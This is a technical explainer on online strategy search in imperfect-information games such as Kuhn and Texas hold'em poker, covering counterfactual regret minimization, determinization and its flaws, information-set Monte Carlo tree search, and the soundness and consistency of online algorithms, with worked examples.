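# Online search with guarantees in imperfect-information games, and how full-history strategies limit its lookahead

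## Hidden-information games and the move from offline to online play

A game has hidden information when a player must act without knowing something that an opponent knew when making an earlier move. Poker has hidden information because each player holds cards that the other cannot see, while chess has none because both players see the whole board. A program for a hidden-information game can work offline, computing a strategy for every possible situation before its first match and then looking up its moves during play. Or it can work online, as chess programs do, computing during the match only for the situations that arise.

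*Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2019) describes a trade-off in which offline computation gives stronger bounds on strategy quality, while online algorithms can produce strong strategies with a fraction of the memory and time. Online algorithms prevailed in chess and Go, but caught up much later in games with hidden information. Researchers long thought sound search was impossible in these games, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021).

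### A three-card game

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and takes one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. After a bet, player 2 either folds, which gives up the pot, or calls, which matches the bet. After a check, player 2 either checks too or bets one chip, and player 1 responds to a bet by folding or calling. If nobody folds, the higher card wins, and the loser is down one chip after two checks or two chips after a called bet.

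Suppose player 1 has the queen, player 2 has the jack, player 1 checks and player 2 bets. This full sequence, including both cards, is a *history*. Player 1 knows only the queen, the check and the bet. This is player 1's *information state* (also called an "information set"), and it groups two histories, since player 2 could have the jack or the king. An observer who sees no cards knows only the check and the bet. This is the *public state*, and it groups six histories, one for each way to deal the cards.

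In the whole game, the players make decisions at 24 histories, which fall into twelve information states (six per player) and four public states. The counts are much larger in two-player Texas hold'em, the form of poker that most of this research uses. Each player gets two private cards, and there are up to five shared cards and four rounds of betting. For the limit version, which fixes the bet sizes, Schmid gives about 3 × 10^17 histories, 3 × 10^14 information states and 3 × 10^11 public states. The no-limit version has about 6 × 10^161 information states.

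Nearly everything that follows assumes *perfect recall*, which means that no player forgets an earlier observation or action. Formally, any two histories in the same information state of a player pass through the same sequence of that player's earlier information states and actions.

A *behavioural strategy* assigns a probability to each available action in each information state. Player 1 cannot call against the jack and fold against the king, because the two histories are in the same information state and must have the same action probabilities.

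The *reach probability* of a history is the product of the probabilities of the chance events and player actions that led to it. If both players act uniformly at random, the history above has probability 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24, where chance contributes the 1/6 and each player contributes a 1/2. With perfect recall, a player's own factor is the same for every history in an information state. A player's *range* at a public state lists this shared factor for each information state the player might be in. If player 1 opens by betting every king, a third of jacks and no queens, player 1's range after a bet is 1 for the king, 1/3 for the jack and 0 for the queen.

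The *counterfactual value* of an information state leaves the player's own factor out. In symbols, for player $i$ and strategies $\sigma$,

$$v_i^\sigma(I)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\,u_i^\sigma(h),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the probability that chance and the opponent contribute to reaching $h$, and $u_i(h)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff from $h$ onward. Take player 1 with the queen after a check and a bet, again under random play. Each of the two histories has weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so its counterfactual value is 0. Folding loses one chip either way, for a value of −1/6. Choosing between them by coin flip gives −1/12.

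### Equilibrium and exploitability

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Kuhn poker has a whole family of them, which *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists. Player 1 may pick any bluffing rate α between 0 and 1/3, and the rest follows:

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opens: probability of betting | α | 0 | 3α |
| Player 1 has checked and faces a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
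| Player 2 after a check: probability of betting | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 after a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent between two choices. Player 1 bets the king three times as often as the jack, so when player 2 holds the queen and sees a bet, player 1 has the king three times in four. Calling then earns player 2 an average of 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1, the same as folding. Player 2 calls with the queen just often enough that bluffing with the jack earns player 1 the same as giving up. Neither player can gain by changing one of these choices. The mixing is essential, because if player 1 bet only kings, player 2 would never call with a queen.

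In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, called the *value* of the game. Here the value is −1/18 of a chip per hand for player 1. An equilibrium strategy earns at least the game's value against any opponent, which is why researchers in this area aim for equilibrium. This guarantee does not hold in games that have more players or are not zero-sum. Burch (2017) notes in *Time and Space* that such games have no unique value and that a player's equilibrium strategy may be a poor reply to opponents who follow a different equilibrium.

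*Exploitability* is how much more than the value of the game an opponent wins by best-responding to a fixed strategy. If player 1 acts at random, a best-responding player 2 wins 5/12 of a chip per hand. In equilibrium, player 2 would win only 1/18, so player 1's exploitability is 13/36, or about 0.36. A random player 2 has a higher exploitability, 5/9. The average of the two is 0.4583, which *BluffJAX* (2026) reports for uniform random play. Some papers add the two players' figures instead of averaging them, so published numbers can differ by a factor of two.

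### Counterfactual regret minimization

A linear program can find an equilibrium of a small game like this one exactly, but its memory needs grow too fast for anything like hold'em. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which became the standard method, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The *regret* for an action is how much more a player would have earned by always taking it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at each information state. A simple rule that drives down each regret locally therefore drives down the total as well.

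The two players' strategies start out uniform and improve against each other. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Turn accumulated regrets into a strategy by *regret matching*: play each action in proportion to its positive regret, $\sigma^{t+1}(I,a)=R^t(I,a)^+/\sum_b R^t(I,b)^+$, and play uniformly if no regret is positive.
2. Add this strategy to a running average, weighting it at each information state by the player's own probability of getting there.
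3. Compute the counterfactual value of every action at every information state.
4. Increase each action's regret by $v(I,a)-v(I)$, the gap between that action's value and the value of what the player actually did.

In the first iteration on Kuhn poker, player 1 with a queen facing a bet has a regret of 0 − (−1/12) = 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. Only calling has positive regret, so the second strategy always calls there. The same calculation at the opening move favours betting with all three cards, so the second strategy always bets, even with the queen, which no equilibrium bets. This overshooting is normal. The individual strategies can oscillate, as Šustr and colleagues point out, and only their average is guaranteed to converge.

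The second iteration also shows why counterfactual values are useful. Player 1 now never checks, so player 1 never reaches the state of holding a queen and facing a bet, and ordinary expected values there would be zero. Counterfactual values ignore whether player 1's own choices lead there, so learning continues. Player 2 now bets both the jack and the king after every check, and the regret for folding drops by another 1/3. The average strategy gives this iteration no weight at that state.

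After $T$ iterations, a player's average regret is at most $\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt T$, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of that player's information states, and $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regrets are below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies. The guaranteed error therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

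CFR's worst-case bound for Kuhn poker is about $34/\sqrt T$, so guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 would take more than eleven million iterations. Burch reports that on many problems the error falls faster than the bound, in some cases at close to $1/T$. Burch lists this, CFR's small memory needs, and its lack of parameters to tune among the reasons it is more popular than methods with better worst-case rates.

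### Sampling the tree

The basic algorithm walks through the entire game tree on every iteration. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues described Monte Carlo CFR in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. It visits only a sampled part of the tree and divides each payoff by the probability of having sampled it. This gives rarely sampled outcomes more weight when they appear, so the estimated regrets are correct on average.

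The extreme version, *outcome sampling*, follows a single playthrough. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) works through an example from Kuhn poker in which player 1 bets with the king and player 2 folds the queen. Under uniform play this has probability 1/24. At the information state where player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, the update gives a regret of +1 for calling and −1 for folding, twelve times the true regrets of +1/12 and −1/12. Only four playthroughs pass through that information state, each with probability 1/24, and their regrets for calling are +1, +1, −2 and +2. Weighted by probability, these sum to exactly 1/12, but the −2 has the wrong sign, which gives some idea of how noisy the method is.

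With this noise, the bound on regret still falls as $1/\sqrt T$, but it holds only with a chosen probability. For outcome sampling, the bound is also larger by a factor of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any relevant ending. Another variant, *external sampling*, samples the moves of chance and the opponent but tries all of the player's own actions. It needs only a constant factor more iterations than full CFR, and each iteration is much faster. On a one-card poker game with a 500-card deck, Lanctot and colleagues measured 28 seconds for a full pass, 99 microseconds for external sampling and 46 microseconds for outcome sampling.

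### From solving in advance to solving during play

Even with CFR, hold'em was too big to solve directly. Burch puts the storage for a complete limit hold'em strategy at 131 terabytes, after removing equivalent card combinations. The standard answer was *abstraction*: build a smaller game that resembles the real one, solve that offline, and use its strategy in the real game. In 2007 Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten "buckets" per betting round by a measure of their strength, and treated all hands in a bucket alike. This cut roughly 3 × 10^14 information states to 57 million. Two billion sampled iterations, in under two weeks on four processors, produced a strategy that an opponent could exploit for only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. (Folding every hand loses 750.)

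That figure, however, applies only to an opponent confined to the same abstraction and guarantees nothing in the full game. Burch describes cases in which a strictly finer abstraction gives a more exploitable strategy, though in poker finer abstractions have generally done better. Abstractions of no-limit hold'em also keep only a few bet sizes, so when an opponent bets some other amount, the precomputed strategy has no obvious entry to use.

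Real-time subgame solving computes a strategy during the match for a *subgame*, the part of the game that follows from a given public state. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) dates its start to 2006, when Gilpin and Sandholm presented the program GS1 in their paper on real-time equilibrium computation. GS1 solved an abstract version of the first two betting rounds offline. After those rounds, it updated the probability of each possible hand from the bets and cards so far, then solved the last two rounds during play. The update depends on a guess about how the opponent had been playing, and the method does not protect the program if the guess is wrong.

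Researchers also kept developing offline methods. In 2007 Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen, in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games*, returned to analysing all four rounds together in advance. As late as 2015 Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*, described abstraction followed by an equilibrium solver as the leading approach. The biggest offline success came that same year, when a group that included Burch solved limit hold'em with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. The remaining error was too small to detect in a human lifetime of play.

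No-limit hold'em has more than 10^140 times as many information states, and the successful approach there combined the two methods. The program computes a coarse strategy for the whole game in advance, the *blueprint*, and refines it during play by solving the current subgame. Kubíček and colleagues consider subgame solving the main reason programs reached superhuman play at two-player no-limit hold'em and at dark chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. They also credit it for superhuman play at multiplayer hold'em, where the two-player zero-sum guarantees no longer apply. DeepStack, the first program to beat professionals at the two-player no-limit game, re-solves as it plays.

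A match passes through a tiny fraction of the possible situations, so a program that computes during play can work only on those and keep nothing else in memory. Offline play has the advantage of producing a fixed strategy that can be tested. If the game is small enough to traverse, finding the best response to that strategy takes about as much computation as one CFR iteration and shows how the strategy performs against its worst-case opponent. An online player never produces its whole strategy. It computes each piece at a different moment, from different assumptions about earlier play, and the pieces may not form a strategy close to an equilibrium.

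Whether online play can have guarantees therefore depends on two questions. The first is safety, or how a program can compute its strategy piece by piece without conceding more to any opponent than a good precomputed strategy would. The second is how far ahead the program can search, since it must account for every history it cannot rule out before it considers any future moves. In limit hold'em, a public state groups about a million histories on average.

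## Why the current position cannot be solved on its own

A chess program can choose a move by searching a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the game. It estimates the value of each position where the search stops, then works backwards, assuming that the player to move always takes the best option. Turing's chess algorithm of 1950 searched two moves ahead in this way, and Schmid traces the same combination of search and value estimates through checkers and backgammon programs to Deep Blue and AlphaGo. The method works because the value of a chess position depends only on what can still happen from there. If the estimates match the values under perfect play, a program that always picks the move with the best estimate plays perfectly.

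In games with hidden information, the current position cannot be solved on its own. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) show why in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, using a game small enough to check by hand.

### Rock-paper-scissors with higher stakes

The game is rock-paper-scissors with one change: if either player chooses scissors, the winner gets two points instead of one and the loser loses two. Player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret, and then player 2 chooses. Player 1's payoffs are:

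| Player 1 plays | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against this mix, rock earns player 1 an average of 0 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0. Paper and scissors also earn 0.

Suppose player 1 now searches one move ahead and, as in chess, uses the equilibrium value of each history at the depth limit. The three histories, one for each choice, all have value 0, so the search gives player 1 no reason to prefer the equilibrium mix to playing rock every time. But an opponent who notices that player 1 always plays rock can win a point every game by playing paper.

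The zeros are accurate only if player 2 plays the 40/40/20 mix. Player 2 cannot tell the three histories apart, so player 2's best reply depends on how often player 1 makes each choice. If player 1 always plays rock, player 2 should switch to paper, and the value of the "rock" history drops from 0 to −1. The value at the depth limit therefore depends on the strategy the search is supposed to find. Brown and colleagues address this by letting the opponent choose among several continuations at the depth limit.

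### Solving each possible deal as if the cards were face up

Card-playing programs had long used a simpler approach called *determinization*, or perfect information Monte Carlo. The program samples the hidden facts, for example by dealing the unseen cards in some way that fits what it knows. It then solves the resulting game as if every card were face up. After many samples $h_1,\dots,h_K$, it plays the action with the best total,

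$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{k=1}^{K}V(h_k,a),$$

where $V(h_k,a)$ is the value of action $a$ when both players can see everything.

This approach made bridge programs much stronger. Ginsberg described those from before 1994 as "hopelessly weak" (quoted in Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010, *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*). His own program, GIB, introduced in 1998, got most of its strength from determinization and by 2001 played at about the level of human experts.

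Determinization makes two kinds of error, strategy fusion and non-locality, and taking more samples removes neither. Frank and Basin (1996) analysed both in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, using bridge as their example.

### Strategy fusion

*Strategy fusion* occurs when the calculation picks a different action for each sampled history, even though the player cannot tell those histories apart and so must act the same way in all of them. Long and colleagues illustrate it with a tree in which a player faces two equally likely cases without knowing which is real. Moving right wins in both cases, for a payoff of 1. Moving left leads to a second choice, between actions *a* and *b*. Action *a* wins in the first case and loses in the second, while *b* does the opposite. If a loss counts as −1, moving left is worth 0 on average, because the player can only guess.

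Determinization gives a different answer. With each case face up, moving left wins if the program then plays *a* in the first case and *b* in the second. Moving left therefore averages 1, the same as moving right, so the program may give up a certain win for a coin flip. The overestimate is harmless if moving right always loses, since left is then the better move.

Fusion can also make a program too pessimistic. In *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave add an option to rock-paper-scissors that lets player 1 leave at the start and take −0.6. Playing is worth 0, so leaving is a mistake. But in every determinized game player 2 sees player 1's choice and beats it, so playing looks worth −1 and the program leaves, taking −0.6.

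For the same reason, a determinizing program never makes a move to gain or hide information. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) cites this objection from Russell and Norvig, whose textbook calls the method "averaging over clairvoyance".

### Non-locality

*Non-locality* means that the right action at one point in the game depends on other parts of the game that play can no longer reach from there. In an example from Long and colleagues, player 1 knows which of two cases is real and player 2 does not. Player 1 can win immediately in the first case, so if player 2 gets a turn, the second case must be real and player 2 can act accordingly. A program that samples the two cases equally doesn't account for this and picks player 2's move at random.

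Better inference would solve that example, and both Cowling and colleagues and Arjonilla and colleagues suggest inference as a remedy for non-locality. But it is not always enough, as Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling (2015), in *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games*, demonstrate. Their game amounts to the following:

- A coin lands heads or tails, and player 1 chooses left or right without seeing it.
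- On heads, the game ends. Player 1 gets 1 for left and 0 for right.
- On tails, player 2 also chooses left or right, without seeing player 1's choice. Player 1 gets 3 if the choices match and 0 if they differ.

Player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. If player 2 chooses left with probability $p$, player 1 expects

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 3p\ \text{ from left},\qquad \tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 3(1-p)\ \text{ from right}.$$

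Player 2 does best by making these equal, which gives $p=1/3$ and an expected payoff of 1 for player 1. If player 2 chooses left half the time instead, player 1 can always choose left and get 1.25.

In equilibrium, player 1 chooses left and right equally often, so the two possible histories are equally likely when player 2's turn comes. If player 2 starts a search at that point with these beliefs, player 2's left and right moves each concede 1.5 on average, so nothing in the search favours a probability of 1/3 over 1/2.

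The missing information is the payoff for choosing left on heads. If that payoff were $x$ instead of 1, the correct probability would be $(3-x)/6$, which is 1/6 for $x=2$. By the time player 2 moves, the coin has landed tails and nobody can receive $x$, but player 2 still needs to know it because it affects how tempting left was for player 1, and player 2 has to offset that temptation. Subgame solving that relies only on estimated beliefs has the same problem, which is why the safe versions add constraints from outside the subgame.

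### Delaying the face-up assumption

Arjonilla and colleagues propose Extended Perfect Information Monte Carlo, which reduces strategy fusion by keeping information hidden for longer. The program samples a history, plays $d$ random actions from it, and then evaluates the resulting position as if all information were visible. Repeating this builds a small game $d$ actions deep, with an average score at each end point. The program then solves this game with a method that works on information states, such as CFR+, so neither player can choose differently in histories they cannot tell apart.

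With $d=1$, this is ordinary determinization. In the game where player 1 can leave, $d=2$ reaches the end of the game, so the program correctly chooses to play. Arjonilla and colleagues prove that increasing $d$ never increases the number of information states with strategy fusion, and that fusion disappears once $d$ covers the whole game. In dark chess on a 4×4 board, the program with a 100-second budget won 45% of the time with $d=1$ and 80% with $d=3$ against a determinizing opponent with one second. The extra depth did not help in Battleship or a simple card game, where most observations are public.

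Any strategy fusion deeper than $d$ remains. Each end point of the small game also has a fixed score, so a player's strategy inside the small game cannot change how the opponent responds beyond it, as in the one-move search of rock-paper-scissors. Non-locality also remains, because the small game starts at the current information state and leaves out the rest of the game.

### Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search

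Monte Carlo tree search, which became popular through its success in Go, evaluates moves by simulating many games to the end. It stores the results in a tree that grows towards the more promising moves. A determinizing version needs a separate tree for each sample, so a budget of 10,000 simulations might go into 40 trees with 250 simulations each. Cowling and colleagues put all the simulations into one tree, in which each node represents an information state of the searching player. One iteration works as follows:

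1. Sample a history at random from the current information state. This fixes the hidden facts for the iteration.
2. Move down the tree, considering only actions that are legal given those facts. At each node, choose the action with the highest score $\bar r+c\sqrt{\ln n/m}$. Here $\bar r$ is the action's average reward for the player to move, $m$ is how often the search has chosen it, $n$ is how often it was available, and $c$ is a constant that controls exploration.
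3. On reaching a legal action that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it.
4. Play random moves to the end of the game.
5. Update the average reward and the counts at every node along the way.

When time runs out, the program plays the action that it chose most often at the root.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses the number of visits to the parent node for $n$. Cowling and colleagues changed this because the legal actions vary between samples. For example, an opponent can play an ace only in samples where the opponent holds one. With the usual count, the search would run too many simulations of rarely available actions.

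Pooling the results by information state removes the fusion in the earlier example. Both cases now share a single node for the choice between *a* and *b*. Each action wins in half of the samples and loses in the other half, so its average approaches 0. Moving left is therefore worth about 0, while moving right is worth 1. In games where opponents make hidden moves, another version keeps one tree per player and merges any moves that the player cannot tell apart.

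However, a single tree has to hold every action that is legal in any sample. In Dou Di Zhu, a three-player card game, Cowling and colleagues counted about 88 possible leading plays by the opponents in a typical deal, but about 1,500 across 1,000 sampled deals. With 10,000 simulations, the search rarely went deeper than the points where an opponent led.

Removing strategy fusion does not produce an equilibrium. Every iteration starts from the current information state, so in the coin game the search never explores what happens on heads. Lisý and colleagues point out that it will recommend choosing left and right equally often, even if it samples from the correct beliefs. The scoring rule in step 2 is also designed to find a single best action, while an equilibrium may require an exact mix of actions.

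Another flaw in the samples from step 1 is that they vary the opponent's cards but never the searcher's own. The simulated opponent therefore effectively knows the searcher's hand, and the program cannot find ways to exploit the opponent's ignorance. Randomizing the searcher's own cards does not solve this, because the program would then plan as if it would forget its hand after the current move. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) presents a later variant that addresses a problem with the models of other players, which is especially severe in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

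More computation can even make the strategy worse. Lisý and colleagues tested the method on a bidding game (Goofspiel), a dice game and a small poker game. With the standard scoring rule, the whole-game strategy in all three became less exploitable at first, then more exploitable as the search continued. Replacing the rule with regret matching prevented this reversal. But when the program started a new search at each move of Goofspiel, both versions became more exploitable with more time per move.

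Cowling and colleagues saw a related effect in a four-in-a-row game where neither player sees the other's marks. With more than about 1.5 seconds per move, their search performed worse relative to determinization. They explain that it often wrongly rated its position as already lost against an all-knowing opponent, and then moved at random because it rated every move equally bad.

### Why these methods still win

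To study why determinization plays so well, Long and colleagues generated small random game trees and matched it against an equilibrium player. Determinization did worst in trees where the last move often decided the outcome. It did much better when earlier moves usually decided it, or when play revealed the hidden information quickly.

Trick-taking card games have both advantages. Every card played rules out some deals, and in skat and hearts the last real choice made no difference to the result in at least 80% of cases. For random trees with properties like skat's, determinization lost only about 0.1 points per game to the equilibrium player, on a scale from −1 to 1. Skat has three players, so the equilibrium guarantees do not apply, but Long and colleagues also compared determinization with CFR on the last three tricks. They estimated that a player using determinization there would lose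 11.3 points through its mistakes over a 180-deal tournament, where results have a standard deviation of 778.

Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search also won 30 of 64 games against experienced players, some of them experts, in a two-player board game similar to Stratego. Lisý and colleagues found that it could beat a search with an equilibrium guarantee when computation time was short. They suggest that in poker, with so little time, running enough simulations to avoid bad moves matters more than guessing the opponent's private cards or hiding one's own.

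When Long and colleagues matched determinization against an equilibrium player in Kuhn poker, it earned exactly the value of the game from either seat. It did so even though the game should suit it badly, since play reveals no cards until the end. It lost nothing extra because it never chose a dominated action, one that is never better than some alternative. But against a best-responding opponent it lost 0.166 chips per hand as player 2, a seat that should win 0.056. Its exploitability in that seat is about 0.22, compared with 0.56 for random play.

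## What a guarantee means for a player that computes as it goes

Exploitability measures a fixed strategy, which an online program does not have, so researchers constructed one. In a procedure called *tabularization*, they queried the program at every information state in turn, recorded the answers in a table, and computed the table's exploitability. Lisý and colleagues also used a version that needed less computation. It built a strategy from a small number of matches and assumed uniform play at information states that never came up.

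*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows that a program can lose even when the table describing its play is unexploitable. The program may remember earlier matches, or compute a different answer each time it reaches the same information state, but the table holds only one answer per state. Schmid gives the example of a program that plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed cycle. It plays each action a third of the time, as in equilibrium, but an opponent who knows the cycle wins every match.

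### Coordinated Matching Pennies

Šustr and colleagues' main example is a small game called Coordinated Matching Pennies. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. A fair chance event then puts player 2 in one of two information states, $s_1$ or $s_2$, and both players see which. Player 2 then chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ.

Let $p$ be the probability that player 2 plays heads in $s_1$, and $q$ the probability of heads in $s_2$. Player 1's expected payoff from choosing heads is

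$$\tfrac12(2p-1)+\tfrac12(2q-1)=p+q-1,$$

and from choosing tails it is the negative of that. Player 2 is therefore unexploitable exactly when $p+q=1$. Playing heads in $s_1$ and tails in $s_2$ is an equilibrium strategy, and so is flipping a coin in both. Player 2 can do anything at all in $s_1$, provided that the play in $s_2$ makes up for it.

The PlayCache algorithm plays as player 2 and keeps a cache of its past answers:

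1. If the cache is empty, play heads and store "heads" for the current information state.
2. If the cache has an entry for the current information state, play that entry.
3. If the cache has an entry only for the other information state, play tails and store "tails" for the current one.

Querying PlayCache at $s_1$ and then at $s_2$ gives heads and tails, so $p=1$ and $q=0$. Querying in the opposite order gives $p=0$ and $q=1$. Both tables have zero exploitability. But in the first real match the cache is empty, so PlayCache plays heads whether it is at $s_1$ or $s_2$. Player 1 is certain to win by choosing heads.

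The tables are wrong because the order of the queries can't be chosen freely. In a real first match, chance decides which information state comes first, and PlayCache plays heads in whichever one it is. Its effective strategy for the match is therefore $p=q=1$, which appears in neither table.

From the second match on, one information state has heads and the other has tails (or will get it on the first visit), so player 1 averages zero with either choice. PlayCache therefore loses one point in total, or $1/k$ per match over $k$ matches. A version that cleared the cache after every match would always play heads and could lose a point each time.

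### Soundness

To cover such cases, Šustr and colleagues define an online algorithm as a function

$$\Omega:(s,\theta)\mapsto(\text{action probabilities at }s,\ \theta'),$$

where $s$ is the current information state and $\theta$ is the algorithm's internal state, meaning anything it carries along, such as a cache or a store of regrets. The algorithm returns action probabilities and an updated internal state $\theta'$. It is *stateless* if its answers never depend on $\theta$, in which case it amounts to a fixed strategy. Random numbers used in the computation count as part of the initial internal state, so a sampling search whose answers vary from run to run is not stateless.

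An algorithm is *(k, ε)-sound* if, over any number of matches $k'\ge k$ and against any opponent $\Omega_2$,

$$\mathbb E_{\Omega,\Omega_2}\Big[\tfrac1{k'}\sum_{j=1}^{k'}u(z_j)\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\sigma,\Omega_2}\Big[\tfrac1{k'}\sum_{j=1}^{k'}u(z_j)\Big].$$

Here $u(z_j)$ is the algorithm's payoff in match $j$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed strategy from an ε-equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. An algorithm that meets this condition from the first match on is *ε-sound*. For a fixed strategy, soundness and exploitability coincide. A sound algorithm need not play like any fixed strategy, however. For example, if every outcome of a game pays zero, an algorithm that plays A, B and C in three successive matches is 0-sound, although no fixed strategy produces that sequence with certainty.

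We can measure soundness with a *response game*, which consists of $k$ matches in a row. It replaces each of the algorithm's decisions with a chance event that has the same probabilities. The opponent is then the only player left, so an ordinary best-response calculation gives the most the opponent can win in total. Against PlayCache, this is one point, however long the series. PlayCache's average loss per match is therefore guaranteed to be at most 1 point over one match and 0.01 over a hundred.

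The response game has to include every way the matches could go, because the algorithm's behaviour may depend on all of them. Even in Coordinated Matching Pennies, a match can go eight ways, so ten matches can go over a billion ways.

This calculation also covers a little less than the definition, because it finds the algorithm's worst case, while the definition compares the algorithm with an ε-equilibrium strategy against the same opponent. For example, a program could win ten points from an opponent's blunder and then lose them through its own mistakes. Its worst case would be no worse than an equilibrium player's, but it would have earned less than that player against the same opponent. The bounds that follow all concern the worst case.

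### Three levels of consistency

The response game is usually too large to solve, so Šustr and colleagues study soundness indirectly, through the ways an algorithm can play like an ε-equilibrium. They define three levels of *consistency*, which differ mainly in the order of "for every" and "there is". In the table, $u^*$ is the value of the game, $N$ is the number of information states the algorithm can face, and $\Delta$ is the highest payoff minus the lowest.

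| Consistency | Requirement | Average reward guaranteed over $k$ matches |
|---|---|---|
| Local | For every series of matches and every information state visited, there is an ε-equilibrium that agrees with the algorithm at that information state | No useful bound |
| Global | For every series of matches, there is an ε-equilibrium that agrees with the algorithm at every information state visited | $u^*-\varepsilon-N\Delta/k$ |
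| Strong global | There is an ε-equilibrium that agrees with the algorithm at every information state visited in every series of matches | $u^*-\varepsilon$ |

Local consistency does not restrict player 2 in Coordinated Matching Pennies, because any $p$ an algorithm uses in $s_1$ is part of an equilibrium with $q=1-p$, and the same holds for any $q$ in $s_2$. Šustr and colleagues take heads in $s_1$ from the equilibrium (1, 0) and an even mix in $s_2$ from the equilibrium (0.5, 0.5). The combination has $p+q=1.5$ and can lose half a point in every match. Always playing heads is also locally consistent.

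This can happen whenever a program solves the game afresh at each decision, the game has several equilibria, and the solver does not always find the same one. Lisý and colleagues introduced Online Outcome Sampling as a search guaranteed to converge to equilibrium, but it is only locally consistent.

Kuhn poker requires similar coordination. Suppose player 1's search with a jack arrives at the equilibrium with bluffing rate α = 1/3, while the searches with a queen or a king arrive at the one with α = 0. Player 1 then bets a jack a third of the time and never bets a queen or a king. Every bet is a bluff, so player 2 can safely call with a queen. A best-responding player 2 wins an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times the 1/18 that player 1 would lose in any equilibrium.

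PlayCache shows how global consistency differs from strong global consistency. After any series of matches, its answers fit one of two equilibria, $p=1,q=0$ or $p=0,q=1$, so it is globally consistent. But chance determines which one during the first match, after player 1 has already chosen. Global consistency allows the equilibrium to depend on how the matches went.

The global bound holds because a globally consistent algorithm can never change an answer. The algorithm can be thought of as filling in a table while it plays. Once the table is full, it plays a fixed ε-equilibrium strategy. Before that, a match that reaches an empty entry loses at most $\Delta$ and fills at least one entry, so the total loss should be at most $N\Delta$.

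An equilibrium strategy may lose in one information state because it wins in another, so an opponent could try to profit from a filled entry while the compensating entry is still empty. Šustr and colleagues prove that this does not raise the total, because the opponent cannot aim for the filled entry without some chance of reaching the empty one, which would then be filled.

For PlayCache, the bound allows a total loss of 2 × 2 = 4 points, while the actual loss is 1. The bound is of little use in a large game. No algorithm can fall short of the game's value by more than $\Delta$ per match anyway, so the bound rules out nothing until the number of matches exceeds the number of information states. In limit hold'em, that would take on the order of 10^14 hands.

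An algorithm with strong global consistency follows the same ε-equilibrium in every match, though nobody has to know or store that equilibrium. The guarantee holds from the first match, and tabularization gives the right answer. Programs that re-solve safely, such as DeepStack, have this property because each new computation has to fit the strategy already in play.

Strong global consistency can be hard to prove directly, but for stateless algorithms it is enough to prove global consistency. For a series of matches that visits every information state, global consistency guarantees that some ε-equilibrium agrees with the algorithm throughout. Since a stateless algorithm always gives the same answer at a given information state, that ε-equilibrium also agrees with it in every other series. Apart from PlayCache, Šustr and colleagues know of no algorithm that is globally but not strongly globally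 consistent.

In *Student of Games*, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) measured a search program for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. Because the program's answers can vary, they fixed a random seed and ran the search at every public state from the start of the game onward, so that each search built on the ones before it. They combined the results into one strategy, repeated this with 50 seeds, and reported the lowest, average and highest exploitability.

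If the program draws a new seed for each match, an opponent who cannot see the seed faces a random mixture of these strategies. No reply to the mixture can win more than the best replies to the individual strategies win on average, so the average exploitability is a fair upper estimate of the mixture's exploitability. This reasoning would fail for PlayCache because its table depends on a chance event inside the match.

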